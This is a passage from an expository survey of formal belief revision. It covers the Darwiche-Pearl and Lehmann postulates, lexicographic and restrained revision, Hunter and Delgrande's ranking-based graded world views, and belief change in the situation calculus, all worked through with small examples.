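| C4 | If κ * β overlaps α, then κ * α * β overlaps α | If β alone would leave α possible, observing α first does not rule it out. | A state in α that was at least as plausible as one outside α stays so. |

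*An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* is one attempt to extend the same four conditions to update, where the world changes between pieces of information. The 2023 paper restates the four conditions together with the conditions on orderings.

C2 cannot hold if revision depends only on the agent's belief state. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves this with an agent that revises by a contradiction, but ordinary observations also show it. Suppose a bird is red, yellow or black, and one person believes it is red while another believes it is yellow. Both learn that it is black, and then that it is not black. By C2, the first report should not affect their final beliefs, so one should again believe that the bird is red and the other that it is yellow. But after the first report both had the belief state {black}, and they then received the same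 information, so an operator on belief states must give them the same final beliefs.

As Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision*, many different rankings have the same belief set, so an operator that returns only a belief set does not determine the next revision. Darwiche and Pearl solved this by revising *epistemic states*, which contain everything that determines how the agent's beliefs would change, such as a plausibility ordering. Belief evolution avoids the problem by applying an AGM operator only once, to the initial beliefs.

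It satisfies all four postulates whenever β is non-empty. If β lies inside α, their intersection is β, which gives C1. If α and β do not overlap, the agent discards α, which gives C2. The conditions in C3 and C4 each imply that κ * β has a state in α. That state is also in β, so the two observations overlap and the agent's final beliefs lie inside both. Only the argument for C2 depends on β being the more recent observation. If α were more reliable than β, the agent would discard β instead and C2 would fail.

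The argument for C3 and C4 also proves a stronger property called *recalcitrance*, which means that an agent that observes α and then β still believes α whenever α and β overlap. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, note that C1, C2 and recalcitrance together characterise lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced in the 1990s. So belief evolution with null actions and recency is lexicographic revision, whichever AGM operator the agent starts with.

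### Is lexicographic revision too strong?

Other operators also satisfy the four postulates. Jin and Thielscher (2005), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, object that the postulates alone are too permissive, since they let an agent discard everything it has newly learned as soon as it learns a fact that contradicts some of its current beliefs. Boutilier's *natural revision* has this problem because it moves only the most plausible states in α to the top and leaves the others where they were. Booth and Meyer retell Darwiche and Pearl's example of someone who sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert then says that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, the observer stops believing that the animal is red, although the expert said nothing about its colour.

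Both papers propose the same extra postulate, which Jin and Thielscher call *independence*. If an agent that observed only β would consider α possible, then an agent that observes α and then β should believe α. Lexicographic revision satisfies this postulate, so belief evolution does too. Booth and Meyer's *restrained revision* satisfies it with the fewest changes to the ordering. It moves the most plausible states in α to the top and otherwise only breaks ties in favour of states in α.

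Booth and Meyer think that lexicographic revision sometimes gives too much weight to recent information. In their example, visitors to a wildlife park see a distant creature that is clearly red. A local tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird. When it comes closer, they see that it is not a bird. The visitors should still believe that it is red and give up the local's rule, but under lexicographic revision they keep the rule and conclude that the creature is not red.

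Darwiche and Pearl's murder case supports the opposite conclusion. An investigator believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then gets persuasive evidence against John, and then against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the investigator should conclude that both were involved. The table shows each operator's result in the three stories, assuming the agent initially considers all the states its beliefs rule out equally plausible.

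| Operator | Strange animal, not a bird | Creature in the park | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural revision | no opinion on colour | red | Mary alone |
| restrained revision | red | red | Mary alone |
| lexicographic revision | red | not red | John and Mary |

No row gives the intended result in every case. In the park and in the murder case, an agent has an opinion and receives two pieces of information that can both be true only if the opinion is false. In both cases, the agent gives up the opinion under lexicographic revision and the earlier piece of information under restrained revision.

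The two opinions have different sources, though. The investigator assumes that exactly one person committed the murder, while the visitors saw the creature's colour. Belief evolution can represent this difference if the modeller does not rank observations by recency. The modeller puts the murder assumption in the initial beliefs, which every observation outranks, and treats the creature's redness as an observation more reliable than the local's rule. The investigator then blames both suspects, and the visitors reject the rule. The modeller has to supply these reliabilities because the orderings do not contain them.

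### Observations that add nothing

Daniel Lehmann proposed another set of postulates for repeated revision in 1995. Three of them describe observations that he considered superfluous. Let O and O′ be sequences of observations, let a dot join sequences, and let κ ∘ O be the agent's beliefs after O when every action is null.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | If κ ∘ O ⊆ α, then κ ∘ (O · O′) = κ ∘ (O · α · O′) | The agent can skip an observation of something it already believes. |
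| L5 | If β ⊆ α, then κ ∘ (O · α · β · O′) = κ ∘ (O · β · O′) | It can skip an observation if a more specific one comes next. |
| L6 | If κ ∘ (O · α) overlaps β, then κ ∘ (O · α · β · O′) = κ ∘ (O · α · (α ∩ β) · O′) | If β is possible after α, learning β next is the same as learning α and β together. |

Hunter and Delgrande show that belief evolution violates all three postulates, using the example of a bird's colour. The agent initially believes that the bird is red, and the only other possible colours are yellow and black. Each row below gives two sequences that are equivalent under one of the postulates, with the agent's final belief in brackets.

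| Postulate | One sequence | Supposedly equivalent sequence |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | black, not black (red) | black, not red, not black (yellow) |
| L5 | black, not black (red) | not red, black, not black (yellow) |
| L6 | black, not red, not yellow, not black (red) | black, not red, black, not black (yellow) |

In the L4 row, the agent always keeps the latest report, that the bird is not black, and so discards the earlier report that it is black. If it has heard nothing else, it returns to its initial belief that the bird is red. If somebody has also told it that the bird is not red, the agent keeps that report too, because it is compatible with the latest one, and concludes that the bird is yellow.

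The agent's answer in the longer sequence seems right. When it heard "not red", it already believed that the bird was black, so the report told it nothing new. But that belief rested on a single report, which turned out to be wrong, and the "not red" report did not depend on it. L4 would require the agent to return to believing that the bird is red, although somebody has said that it is not. Hunter and Delgrande defend the agent's answer by arguing that later observations can give new meaning to an observation that seemed superfluous. They prove that belief evolution satisfies weaker versions of L4, L5 and L6 that omit O′ and so concern only what the agent believes immediately afterwards.

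The dispute depends on what it means for an observation to add nothing. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) calls a revision redundant if removing it leaves the same epistemic state, which is a stricter test than leaving the same beliefs. "Not red" is not redundant by this test. If the agent initially found yellow and black equally plausible, its ordering after the report of a black bird is black, then red, then yellow. After "not red" as well, the ordering is black, then yellow, then red. The agent's beliefs are the same, but its second choice has changed from red to yellow. A redundant observation can never matter later, because every later action and revision starts from the same ordering with or without it.

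Booth and Meyer accept that repeated information can have this kind of effect. Under the independence postulate, hearing α can strengthen an agent's existing belief in α, so the agent is more likely to keep that belief after the next surprise.

Lehmann's postulates are more attractive when the reports are not independent. Suppose that one witness says that the bird is black and then adds that it is therefore not red. If the witness was wrong about black, the inference is no evidence against red, and the agent has no reason to conclude that the bird is yellow. The formalism represents an inference and a second sighting in the same way, as sets of states, so the modeller has to leave out reports that merely follow from others.

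Belief evolution also treats independent reports unevenly. Suppose the second witness says "black" instead of "not red", a stronger claim that implies the bird is not red. When the agent then learns that the bird is not black, it discards both reports and goes back to believing that the bird is red, so the vaguer witness has more influence than the precise one. L6 fails for the same reason, because the agent discards "black" as a whole but can keep one of the separate reports "not red" and "not yellow".

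Redundancy also matters for storage. Twenty fluents give more than a million states, so an agent can seldom write out its full ordering. Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, points out that the most compact of the four common ways to store an ordering is a list of observations that produces it by lexicographic revision. Twenty observations, one for each fluent, are enough to put all these states in a strict order. An agent that replaced its history with an ordering may therefore end up storing a history again, ideally a shorter one.

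Liberatore works out when the agent can delete the oldest entry in such a list, if it started with no opinions. With only two entries, it can do so exactly when the older one is always false, always true, or equivalent to the newer one or its negation. "Not red" followed by "black" meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to keep both. In a longer list, it can delete the oldest entry if and only if, in every state, the truth values of the other entries determine whether the oldest is true. Once the oldest entry is redundant, it stays redundant whatever the agent observes later. Testing for redundancy is coNP-complete even with two entries, so no known method is fast in every case.

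## When the agent may be wrong about what happened

An agent that uses belief evolution can doubt its initial beliefs and its observations, but never its record of actions. Suppose it believes that a lamp is on, toggles the switch, and sees that the lamp is still on. It will conclude that the lamp was off at the start, however sure it was that the lamp was on. A person might also suspect that they had missed the switch, misread the scene, or failed to notice somebody else touching the lamp.

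To choose among these explanations, the agent has to compare how confident it is in a belief, an action and an observation. A plausibility ordering of states doesn't allow this comparison, because it leaves out actions and doesn't measure how much more plausible one state is than another. Hunter and Delgrande (2015) therefore replace orderings with numbers, which they assign to actions as well as states.

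### Ranks and strengths

The numbers come from a theory by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who first called his functions "ordinal conditional functions" and later adopted the name "ranking functions" from Goldszmidt and Pearl. Boutilier's ranks for the book and the glasses also came from a ranking function. A ranking function r gives 0 to at least one state, and a higher number means stronger disbelief. The rank of a set of states is the lowest rank among its members. An agent believes a claim if every state where the claim is false has a rank above 0, and the lowest of those ranks is the *firmness* of the belief.

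Ranks have a clear advantage over probabilities as a model of belief because an agent that believes two claims always believes their conjunction. It believes the conjunction as firmly as the less firmly believed of the two claims. If an agent instead believes whatever has a probability above 0.9, it can believe two independent claims that each have probability 0.92 without believing their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.85.

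The *conditional rank* of β given α is r(α ∩ β) − r(α). Spohn's learning rule, conditionalization, keeps these conditional ranks fixed. To learn α with firmness m, the agent shifts the states in α together so that their lowest rank is 0, and shifts the states outside α together so that their lowest rank is m. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, illustrates this with someone who knows only Tweety's name, then learns with firmness 2 that Tweety is a bird, and then with firmness 1 that Tweety is a penguin.

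| Tweety is | At first | After "bird" | After "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flying bird, not a penguin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a flightless bird, not a penguin | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| a flying penguin | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| a flightless penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a flying non-bird | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a flightless non-bird | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a flying penguin that is not a bird | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| a flightless penguin that is not a bird | 8 | 10 | 9 |

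After "bird", the person believes that Tweety can fly. After "penguin", they believe that Tweety cannot, although nobody has mentioned flying.

Hunter and Delgrande define the *degree of strength* of a ranking function as the gap between its lowest rank and the next lowest. In the last column, the strength is 1. For initial beliefs, strength measures how firmly the agent holds them, and for an observation it measures reliability. An ordering of the states would be the same whether the gap were 1 or 100. If every state has the same rank, the strength is 0 and the function carries no information.

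### Scoring whole histories

A *history* is an alternating sequence of states and actions, ⟨s₀, A₁, s₁, …, Aₙ, sₙ⟩, in which the transition system has an arrow for each step. A *graded world view* is a sequence of functions

⟨OBS₀, ACT₁, OBS₁, …, ACTₙ, OBSₙ⟩.

OBS₀ ranks the states by the agent's initial beliefs, each ACTᵢ ranks the actions that may have occurred at step i, and each later OBSᵢ ranks the states according to what the agent observed after that step. The score of a history is the sum

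OBS₀(s₀) + ACT₁(A₁) + OBS₁(s₁) + … + ACTₙ(Aₙ) + OBSₙ(sₙ),

and the agent believes the histories with the lowest score. Initial beliefs enter the sum in the same way as observations, so new evidence does not automatically defeat them. (Hunter and Delgrande allow other ways of combining the ranks, provided that raising any one rank raises the total. One alternative gives later observations more weight. They use the plain sum unless they state otherwise.)

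Their main example concerns a cookie that Bob leaves on his desk. He knows that Alice is at the desk at step 1 and Eve at step 2. He expects neither of them to touch the cookie, but Alice is a close friend who has shared cookies with him before. Trent, whom Bob considers honest, then reports that the cookie has a bite out of it. The only fluent is BiteTaken, and a bite by either woman makes it true. The action ranks are:

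| | nothing happens | Alice bites | Eve bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| step 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The high ranks cover a bite by somebody who was not at the desk. The state in which the cookie already has a bite out of it has rank 9 in Bob's initial beliefs. Bob observes nothing after step 1, so both states have rank 0 there. After step 2, Trent's report gives rank 9 to the whole cookie and 0 to the bitten one. With two starting states and three possible actions at each step, there are eighteen histories, of which these have the lowest scores:

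| What happened | Ranks above 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice took a bite | 1 for her bite | 1 |
| Eve took a bite | 3 for her bite | 3 |
| both took a bite | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| nobody took a bite, and Trent is wrong | 9 for the report | 9 |
| the cookie had a bite out of it from the start | 9 for the initial belief | 9 |

Until Trent speaks, the best history has no bites in it and a score of 0. After his report, Bob concludes that a bite he had not believed in took place, and he blames Alice. He reaches this conclusion with any numbers that rank Alice's bite lower than both Eve's bite and a false report. In an earlier version, *Using Ranking Functions to Determine Plausible Action Histories*, Hunter and Delgrande consider the case where Trent is unreliable. Bob then ignores the report and believes that nobody touched the cookie.

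Bob can also learn about an earlier step. If he finds out that nothing happened at step 1, he keeps only the histories with the null action there. In the best of these, which has a score of 3, Eve takes the bite. Hunter and Delgrande call such requirements *constraints*, and they use them to work out what an agent would believe no matter what had happened. In their example, Bob sends Alice an encrypted invitation to a party through a mail system that Eve runs, and Alice does not come. Bob worries that Eve read the message and felt left out. He goes through every action Eve could have taken, finds none that would have let her decrypt the message, and concludes that she does not know about the party.

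### A lamp that is still on

For the lamp, let a be the strength of the agent's belief that the lamp was on at first, b the strength of its belief that it toggled the switch, and c the strength of its observation that the lamp is on now. If either the agent toggled the switch or nothing happened, there are four possible histories.

| Lamp at first | Action | Lamp now | Score | What the agent gives up |
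|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | toggle | on | a | its initial belief |
| on | nothing | on | b | the action |
| on | toggle | off | c | the observation |
| off | nothing | off | a + b + c | all three |

The agent gives up the weakest of the three. If it only vaguely remembered the lamp being on, it concludes that the lamp was off. If it was groping for the switch in the dark, it concludes that it missed. If it glanced at the lamp from a bright street, it may conclude that the lamp is off and that it misperceived it. If two are tied for weakest, the agent cannot decide between the corresponding histories.

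Exogenous actions need no extra machinery, since an action ranking doesn't depend on who performs the action, but they do need a step in the sequence. When Boutilier's agent expects an acid and sees blue paper, a modeller can allow for a switch of the contents by adding a step before the dip in which most probably nothing happened (rank 0) but somebody may have switched them (rank 4). Suppose the belief in the acid has strength 2, and the colour of the paper, the dip and the final observation each have strength 10. The explanation that the liquid was a base from the start then scores 2 and a switch scores 4. The agent prefers the lower score, so it decides that it was wrong about the liquid. If it had just tested the liquid, so that its belief had strength 6, it would instead conclude that the contents had been switched. The framework handles only as many events as there are steps, so the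 modeller must guess in advance how many things could have happened unnoticed. Hunter and Delgrande accept this as a limit on the kinds of problem it suits.

The same freedom removes the difficulty with P5. Under P5, an agent whose litmus paper stayed white had to conclude that the paper was plain. An agent with a graded world view can conclude instead that its hand slipped, if it finds that easier to believe.

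### Two reports against a memory

Strengths can also add up. Bob believes, but is not certain, that he turned off the lamp in his office. As he leaves, Alice tells him that it is still on, and a little later Eve tells him the same. Bob should dismiss either report alone but believe the two together. Hunter and Delgrande give his belief that the lamp was on before he acted strength 10, his memory of turning it off strength 3, and each report strength 2. The assumption that nothing happened between the two reports has strength 10.

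| What happened | Score after Alice's report | Score after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bob turned the lamp off, and the reports are wrong | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Bob did not turn the lamp off | 3 | 3 |
| Bob turned it off, and somebody turned it on between the reports | – | 2 + 10 = 12 |

Belief evolution cannot produce this pattern, because its reliability numbers only order the observations. The sum provides the kind of relaxation that Delgrande, Dubois and Lang had suggested for prioritized merging. If every function gives rank 0 to its preferred items and the same rank c to everything else, the agent believes the histories that agree with the most functions. With the three thermometers, this gives the same answer as discarding the fewest readings.

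Addition differs from Spohn's conditionalization, in which m is the firmness of the belief after the agent has learned it. If an agent with no opinion learns "the lamp is on" twice with firmness 2, conditionalization leaves the belief at firmness 2, while adding two reports of strength 2 raises it to 4. Hunter and Delgrande state that adding a suitable function to the ranks always reproduces conditionalization, but their construction does so only if the agent did not already believe the claim. If it did, addition strengthens the belief, while conditionalization resets it to m.

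The sum also does not depend on where a report came from. If Eve is only repeating what she heard from Alice, her report should not count, and Bob should keep believing his memory. The modeller would have to notice this and give Eve's report strength 0.

### A misread price

So far, each observation has had one preferred set of states, with all the others ranked equally. A ranking function can also rank some of the others as more plausible than the rest. For example, Bob receives a gift that he thinks is worth about $7. He glances at the receipt and reads $3, but a 3 looks much like an 8, so he may have misread it. The price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 9, and the action is null, with strength 10.

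| Price | Initial rank | Rank from the receipt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| any other | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Bob concludes that the price is $8, although $8 was not the most plausible price according to either his initial beliefs or the receipt. An AGM operator would have to accept $3. If the receipt had rank 0 for $3 and rank 3 for every other price, $3 and $7 would tie and $8 would score 4. So the result depends on the information that a misread 3 is probably an 8.

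Such a ranking also lets an agent keep part of a report that belief evolution would discard entirely. The colleague who was wrong about the lamp may still be right about the door, so a graded observation can give rank 2 to the states in which one of the two claims is wrong and rank 6 to those in which both are. The agent then keeps the claim about the door unless it has stronger evidence against it. The ranks should be different if the colleague had been looking into the wrong room.

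### Actions that fail

So far, every action has had exactly one result in each state. To allow several, Hunter and Delgrande borrow an idea from Boutilier's generalized update and rank the results as well. An *effect ranking function* δ gives a number to each state that action A may produce from state s, and the score of a history includes this number at every step. A failed action is then one with an implausible result, such as no change.

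Scoring whole histories repairs the formula for belief evolution in the case of the lamp that either lights up or blows its fuse. Suppose both results have rank 0, and the agent toggles the switch and sees that the lamp is off. The history in which the lamp lights up contradicts this observation, while the history in which the fuse blows fits everything and scores 0. The observation therefore counts as evidence about the result of the toggle as well as about the initial state.

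Hunter and Delgrande's own example involves someone who throws a ball of paper at a light switch. The lamp was off and is now on. The agent has reason to think that somebody threw paper, which has rank 1, but somebody may have pressed the switch (rank 2), or nothing may have happened (rank 10). Pressing the switch normally changes the lamp, and failing to do so has rank 10. Thrown paper normally has no effect, and changing the lamp has rank 9. The printed table for the states has the lamp on at first and off at the end, the reverse of the description. With these rows corrected, and a strength of 10 for each, the scores are:

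| Lamp at first | Action | Lamp now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | press | on | 2 |
| off | throw paper | on | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| off | throw paper | off | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| on | throw paper | on | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The agent should believe that somebody pressed the switch. But Hunter and Delgrande state that pressing and throwing tie, and Hunter made the same claim in 2006 with the same action ranks. There is no tie whether the rows are corrected or left as printed, because the problem is symmetrical. The two histories would tie at 10 if the ranks of "press" and "nothing happened" were swapped. This would also make more sense, because an agent that saw no one near the switch should find it easier to believe that nothing happened than that somebody pressed it. The example still shows that an agent may have to weigh a likely event with an unlikely result against an unlikely event with its usual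 result.

An action can fail in two ways. Someone who tries to drop a glass may find it stuck to their hand, or may drop it without breaking it. If the model has only a fluent for whether the glass is broken, both failures produce the same history, which Hunter and Delgrande consider acceptable. A modeller who needs to distinguish them can add a fluent for the glass's location.

They also argue that effect ranks are a convenience, because one can replace each arrow of the transition system with its own action, whose rank is the old action rank plus the effect rank. "Press and light the lamp" would be one action, with rank 2, and "press without effect" another, with rank 12. This requires each new action to be possible only in the state where its arrow starts. Under the usual convention that an action changes nothing where its effect is unspecified, "press and light the lamp" would also be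 available when the lamp is already on, so pressing the switch of a lit lamp and leaving it lit would have rank 2 instead of 12.

### Belief evolution as a special case

Belief evolution corresponds to one way of setting the strengths of actions, observations and initial beliefs. To match the assumptions of Hunter and Delgrande, each action must be stronger than all the observations and initial beliefs combined, and each observation must be stronger than any initial belief. If newer observations are more reliable, each must also outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

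Hunter and Delgrande initially rank each state by its distance from the nearest state that the agent believes possible. They give the i-th observation strength 2ⁱ + d and each of the n actions strength 2ⁿ⁺¹ + d, where d is the largest such distance. They rely on the fact that a power of two exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, but their proof doesn't account for the d added to every strength. As a result, several earlier observations together can outweigh a newer one.

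An example with one lamp shows the failure. The agent believes that the lamp is off, so d is 1. Nothing happens, and four reports arrive: off, off, off, on, with strengths 3, 5, 9 and 17. Believing that the lamp is off contradicts only the last report, which has strength 17. Believing that it is on contradicts the initial belief and the first three reports, whose total strength is 1 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 18. The agent prefers the smaller total, so it rejects the newest report, which belief evolution with recency would keep. Strengths of 2ⁱ⁺ᵈ fix this. The four reports then have strengths 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the total is 32 for "off" and 29 for "on". If actions have strength 2ⁿ⁺¹⁺ᵈ, the result holds in general.

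The sum also covers simpler operations. If the agent adds one action and no observation, the sum gives the ordinary update by the most plausible actions. If it adds a null action and one observation, and both are strong enough, the sum gives AGM revision. A weak observation may not change the agent's beliefs, so the postulate that the agent always accepts new information no longer holds.

### From probabilities to ranks

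The examples work because their numbers were chosen well. Hunter and Delgrande concede that it is hard to assign a rank when the numbers have no obvious scale, whereas most people understand the claim that an action occurred with a certain probability. They therefore give a rule for turning probabilities into ranks. They write all the probabilities in one function as fractions with the lowest common denominator Q, then give an item with probability p/Q the rank Q − p, except that the least probable items get rank Q.

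In the cookie example, let the probabilities at step 1 be 0.5 for nothing, 0.45 for Alice's bite and 0.05 for Eve's. With Q = 20, the ranks are 10, 11 and 20. Subtracting 10 from each, which never changes the order of the histories, gives 0, 1 and 10. The same method gives the correct values for the other functions. If the steps are independent, the probability of a history is proportional to the product of its probabilities. That product is about 0.091 for Alice's bite and 0.071 for Eve's, so the history with the lowest sum is also the most probable.

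Hunter and Delgrande call this a general property of the translation. Hunter and Delgrande (2006), in *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, had made the claim and omitted the proof for lack of space. In 2015 they argued that more probable items have lower ranks, and that a sum grows with each rank while a product shrinks with each smaller probability. But that shows only that both methods prefer a more probable item when everything else is equal. It does not show that they agree when one history does better at one step and worse at another, and in fact they can disagree. Take a null action and three states, with these probabilities:

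| State | Initial probability | Probability from the observation | Product | Sum of translated ranks | Sum of −log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0180 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 0.046 + 1.699 = 1.745 |
| s₂ | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.0441 | 91 + 51 = 142 | 1.046 + 0.310 = 1.356 |
| s₃ | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.0049 | 100 + 51 = 151 | 2.000 + 0.310 = 2.310 |

s₁ has the lowest sum of translated ranks, but s₂ is more than twice as probable. The translation is based on differences between probabilities, while a product depends on their ratios. Lowering one probability in the product by 0.02 makes a history only slightly less probable if the drop is from 0.51 to 0.49, but a third as probable if it is from 0.03 to 0.01.

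Logarithms turn ratios into differences. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, adding the negative logarithms of a history's probabilities gives the negative logarithm of their product, so the history with the lowest sum is always the most probable. Ranks have to be whole numbers, but a modeller can multiply all the logarithms by the same number, such as 100, and round them. The multiplication doesn't change how histories compare, and the rounding matters only for near ties.

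Logarithms also fix a problem with the denominators. Each function has its own Q, so the scale of the ranks depends on how many decimals a probability has. Suppose one witness makes it 0.9 probable that a lamp is on, and another makes it 0.89 probable that it is off. The translation gives the first report strength 9 and the second strength 89. An agent with no prior opinion would then side with the second witness by a wide margin, although the first is slightly more reliable and the product of the probabilities is 0.099 for "on" and 0.089 for "off".

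The logarithmic reading is close to what Spohn intended. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, recall his suggestion that rank i corresponds to a probability of the order of εⁱ, for an infinitely small ε. Multiplying probabilities then amounts to adding ranks, and only the largest term in a sum of probabilities matters, so a set has the lowest rank found among its members. The correspondence is rough when ε is an ordinary small number. Giang and Shenoy take four states with probabilities 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969 and set ε to 0.2. The first two states get rank 0 and the last two rank 1. Together, the last two are more probable than the second state, but the set containing them still has rank 1, while the second state has rank 0.

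Their own method goes through the states from most to least probable and raises the rank by one after each state that is more probable than all the remaining ones combined. The four states then get ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a more probable set never has a higher rank than a less probable one. But the method is meant for a single function, and its ranks lose information needed for a sum over several steps. In the example with s₁, s₂ and s₃, it leaves s₁ and s₂ tied.

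Even with exact logarithms, the agent can believe something that is probably false. Under Hunter and Delgrande's probabilities, the products for all eighteen cookie histories add up to 0.36. The history in which only Alice takes a bite accounts for 0.091 of this, so its probability is about one in four, yet Bob believes it outright. That may be too bold for an agent that wants to act on its beliefs. Kern-Isberner and colleagues would not expect beliefs to match probabilities, since they see ranking theory as an independent theory of belief in which ranks need no probabilistic meaning.

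They describe another source for the numbers. If an agent repeatedly gives up beliefs in the way ranking theory prescribes, the pattern determines its ranks up to multiplication by a constant. The constant does not matter for a single ranking function, but a graded world view adds ranks from several. Multiplying only the ranks for step 1 of the cookie example by 4 raises the rank of Alice's bite from 1 to 4, and Bob then blames Eve. Anyone measuring an agent's confidence in states and its confidence in actions therefore also needs to put both on one scale, for example by asking how the agent would resolve conflicts such as that of the toggled lamp.

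### Steps that depend on each other

Both the sum and the product treat the steps as independent. In 2006, Hunter and Delgrande stated that the likelihood of an action at a given time does not depend on the state of the world, and they left conditional events to later work. In 2015, they acknowledged that actions often depend on one another in practice. A graded world view cannot directly express that Eve is likely to take a bite if Alice has just taken one.

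Suppose that nobody has looked at the cookie yet, and Bob thinks it equally plausible that both women took a bite or that neither did, and less plausible that only one did. Let x and x′ be the ranks of a bite and of nothing at step 1, and let y and y′ be the same for step 2. The first two histories tie, so x + y = x′ + y′. The two histories with a single bite score x + y′ and x′ + y, which add up to the same total as the first two scores. They therefore cannot both score higher, although Bob's beliefs require it. Belief extrapolation does not have this limitation because it ranks whole histories directly.

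Effect ranks can partly solve this problem, because an effect rank depends on the state in which the action occurs, and an action's best result need not have rank 0. The modeller can add a fluent that records whether Alice took a bite, and then give Eve's bite rank 5 if Alice did not and rank 0 if she did. Doing nothing at step 2 would have rank 5 if Alice took a bite and rank 0 otherwise. This method needs an extra fluent for every past event that matters later, and each new fluent doubles the number of states.

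## Belief change in the situation calculus

A state does not record how it came about, so a graded world view needs an extra fluent for each past event that matters later. The basic objects of the *situation calculus*, the logical language of McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 article, are *situations*, each consisting of a starting point and the sequence of actions since then. S₀ is the actual situation before anything has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Two different sequences of actions lead to different situations even if they leave every fluent with the same value, so every situation has exactly one past.

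### Actions and sensors

Fluents take a situation as an argument, so InR1(s) means that the agent is in room 1 in s. Instead of drawing arrows, a modeller writes one *successor state axiom* for each fluent, which gives the conditions under which it is true after an action. If there are two rooms and the action *leave* takes the agent from one to the other, the axiom for InR1 is

InR1(do(a, s)) ≡ (¬InR1(s) ∧ a = leave) ∨ (InR1(s) ∧ a ≠ leave).

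The agent is in room 1 after an action if it was in room 2 and left, or if it was in room 1 and did anything other than leave. Raymond Reiter designed axioms like this one to deal with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. The phrase "anything other than leave" covers every action that doesn't move the agent, so those actions don't need separate axioms.

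Some actions also return a result, 1 or 0. For example, *senselight* returns 1 if the light is on in the room where the agent is. The modeller writes SF(a, s) to mean that action a returns 1 in situation s. Ordinary actions always return 1, so the agent learns nothing from their results.

Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque combined these axioms with Moore's theory of knowledge. In their account, the agent considers several situations possible, which I will call *accessible*. Each sensing action removes the accessible situations in which the sensor would have given a different result. The agent believes whatever is true in all the accessible situations that remain. An agent that starts with a mistaken belief can therefore lose all its accessible situations and then believe everything, including contradictions.

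In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2000), Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues solved this problem by ranking the situations. Let Acc(s) be the set of situations accessible from s, and let pl(s) be the rank of s, where a lower number means more plausible. Their account has three rules:

1. The modeller ranks the initial situations, and actions never change a rank: pl(do(a, s)) = pl(s).
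2. After an action a, the accessible situations are the results of performing a in the ones that were accessible before, minus those that disagree with the actual result: Acc(do(a, s)) = { do(a, s′) : s′ ∈ Acc(s), SF(a, s′) ≡ SF(a, s) }.
3. The agent believes what is true in all the accessible situations of the lowest rank.

An agent can now believe something false and recover, because the situations that it ranked lower are still available when the best ones disappear.

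### Two rooms and a light

In Shapiro and colleagues' main example, the agent is in room 2 and the lights in both rooms are on, but the agent thinks it is in room 1 with the light off. It ranks its initial situations as follows.

| Rank | Agent's location | Light in room 1 | Light in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | room 1 | off | either |
| 1 | room 1 | on | either |
| 2 | room 2 | either | on |

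It then performs four actions.

| Action | Result | Situations that drop out | What the agent now believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| sense the light | on | rank 0 | It is in room 1, and the light there is on. |
| sense whether it is in room 1 | no | rank 1 | It is in room 2. It has no opinion about the light in room 1. |
| leave | – | none | It is in room 1. It still has no opinion about the light there. |
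| sense the light | on | rank 2, if room 1 is dark | The light in room 1 is on. |

The first reading was about room 2, but the agent took it to be about room 1. Its new belief that the light in room 1 was on happened to be true, but the agent had no good reason to hold it. When the agent finds out where it is, it gives up that belief, although no sensor has contradicted it. The belief depended on the agent's location, and the situations at rank 1 included some where the light in room 1 was on and some where it was off.

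### Telling a mistake from a change

The agent stops believing that it is in room 1 when it senses its location, which is a revision. It believes that it is in room 1 again when it leaves room 2, which is an update. The agent can tell these changes apart. After sensing, it believes that a moment ago it was in room 2 but thought it was in room 1. After leaving, it believes that a moment ago it was in room 2 and correctly believed it was.

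To find what the agent believes about its earlier beliefs, one takes the best accessible situations, goes back one action, and checks which situations were accessible from there. After the agent senses its location, the best situations have rank 2. In these situations, the agent was already in room 2 before it sensed, because sensing doesn't move it. But the situations of rank 1 were still accessible then and were the best ones, so the agent now believes that it previously believed it was in room 1.

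This works only if every situation accessible from s has the same accessible situations as s. Shapiro and colleagues require this of the initial situations and prove that actions preserve it. The agent then always has correct beliefs about which claims it believes and which it does not. They also prove that if an agent believes φ, performs an action that never affects φ, and then believes ¬φ, it will also believe that φ was false before the action and that it had believed φ.

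Belief evolution doesn't provide this, because a belief trajectory leaves out what the agent believed at the time.

### Why the ranks stay fixed

Shapiro and colleagues have sensing remove situations, which avoids two problems with introspection that arose when they first tried letting it change the ranks. Suppose the light is on in s, the actual situation, and off in t, which the agent thinks more plausible, and the agent looks at the light. If each situation promotes the situations that agree with it, the successor of s ranks first from the point of view of s, and the successor of t ranks first from the point of view of t. The two situations then no longer share a ranking, and introspection fails. If all the ranks instead change to fit the actual reading, an agent that believes the light is off also believes that, once it has looked, it will believe that the light is on.

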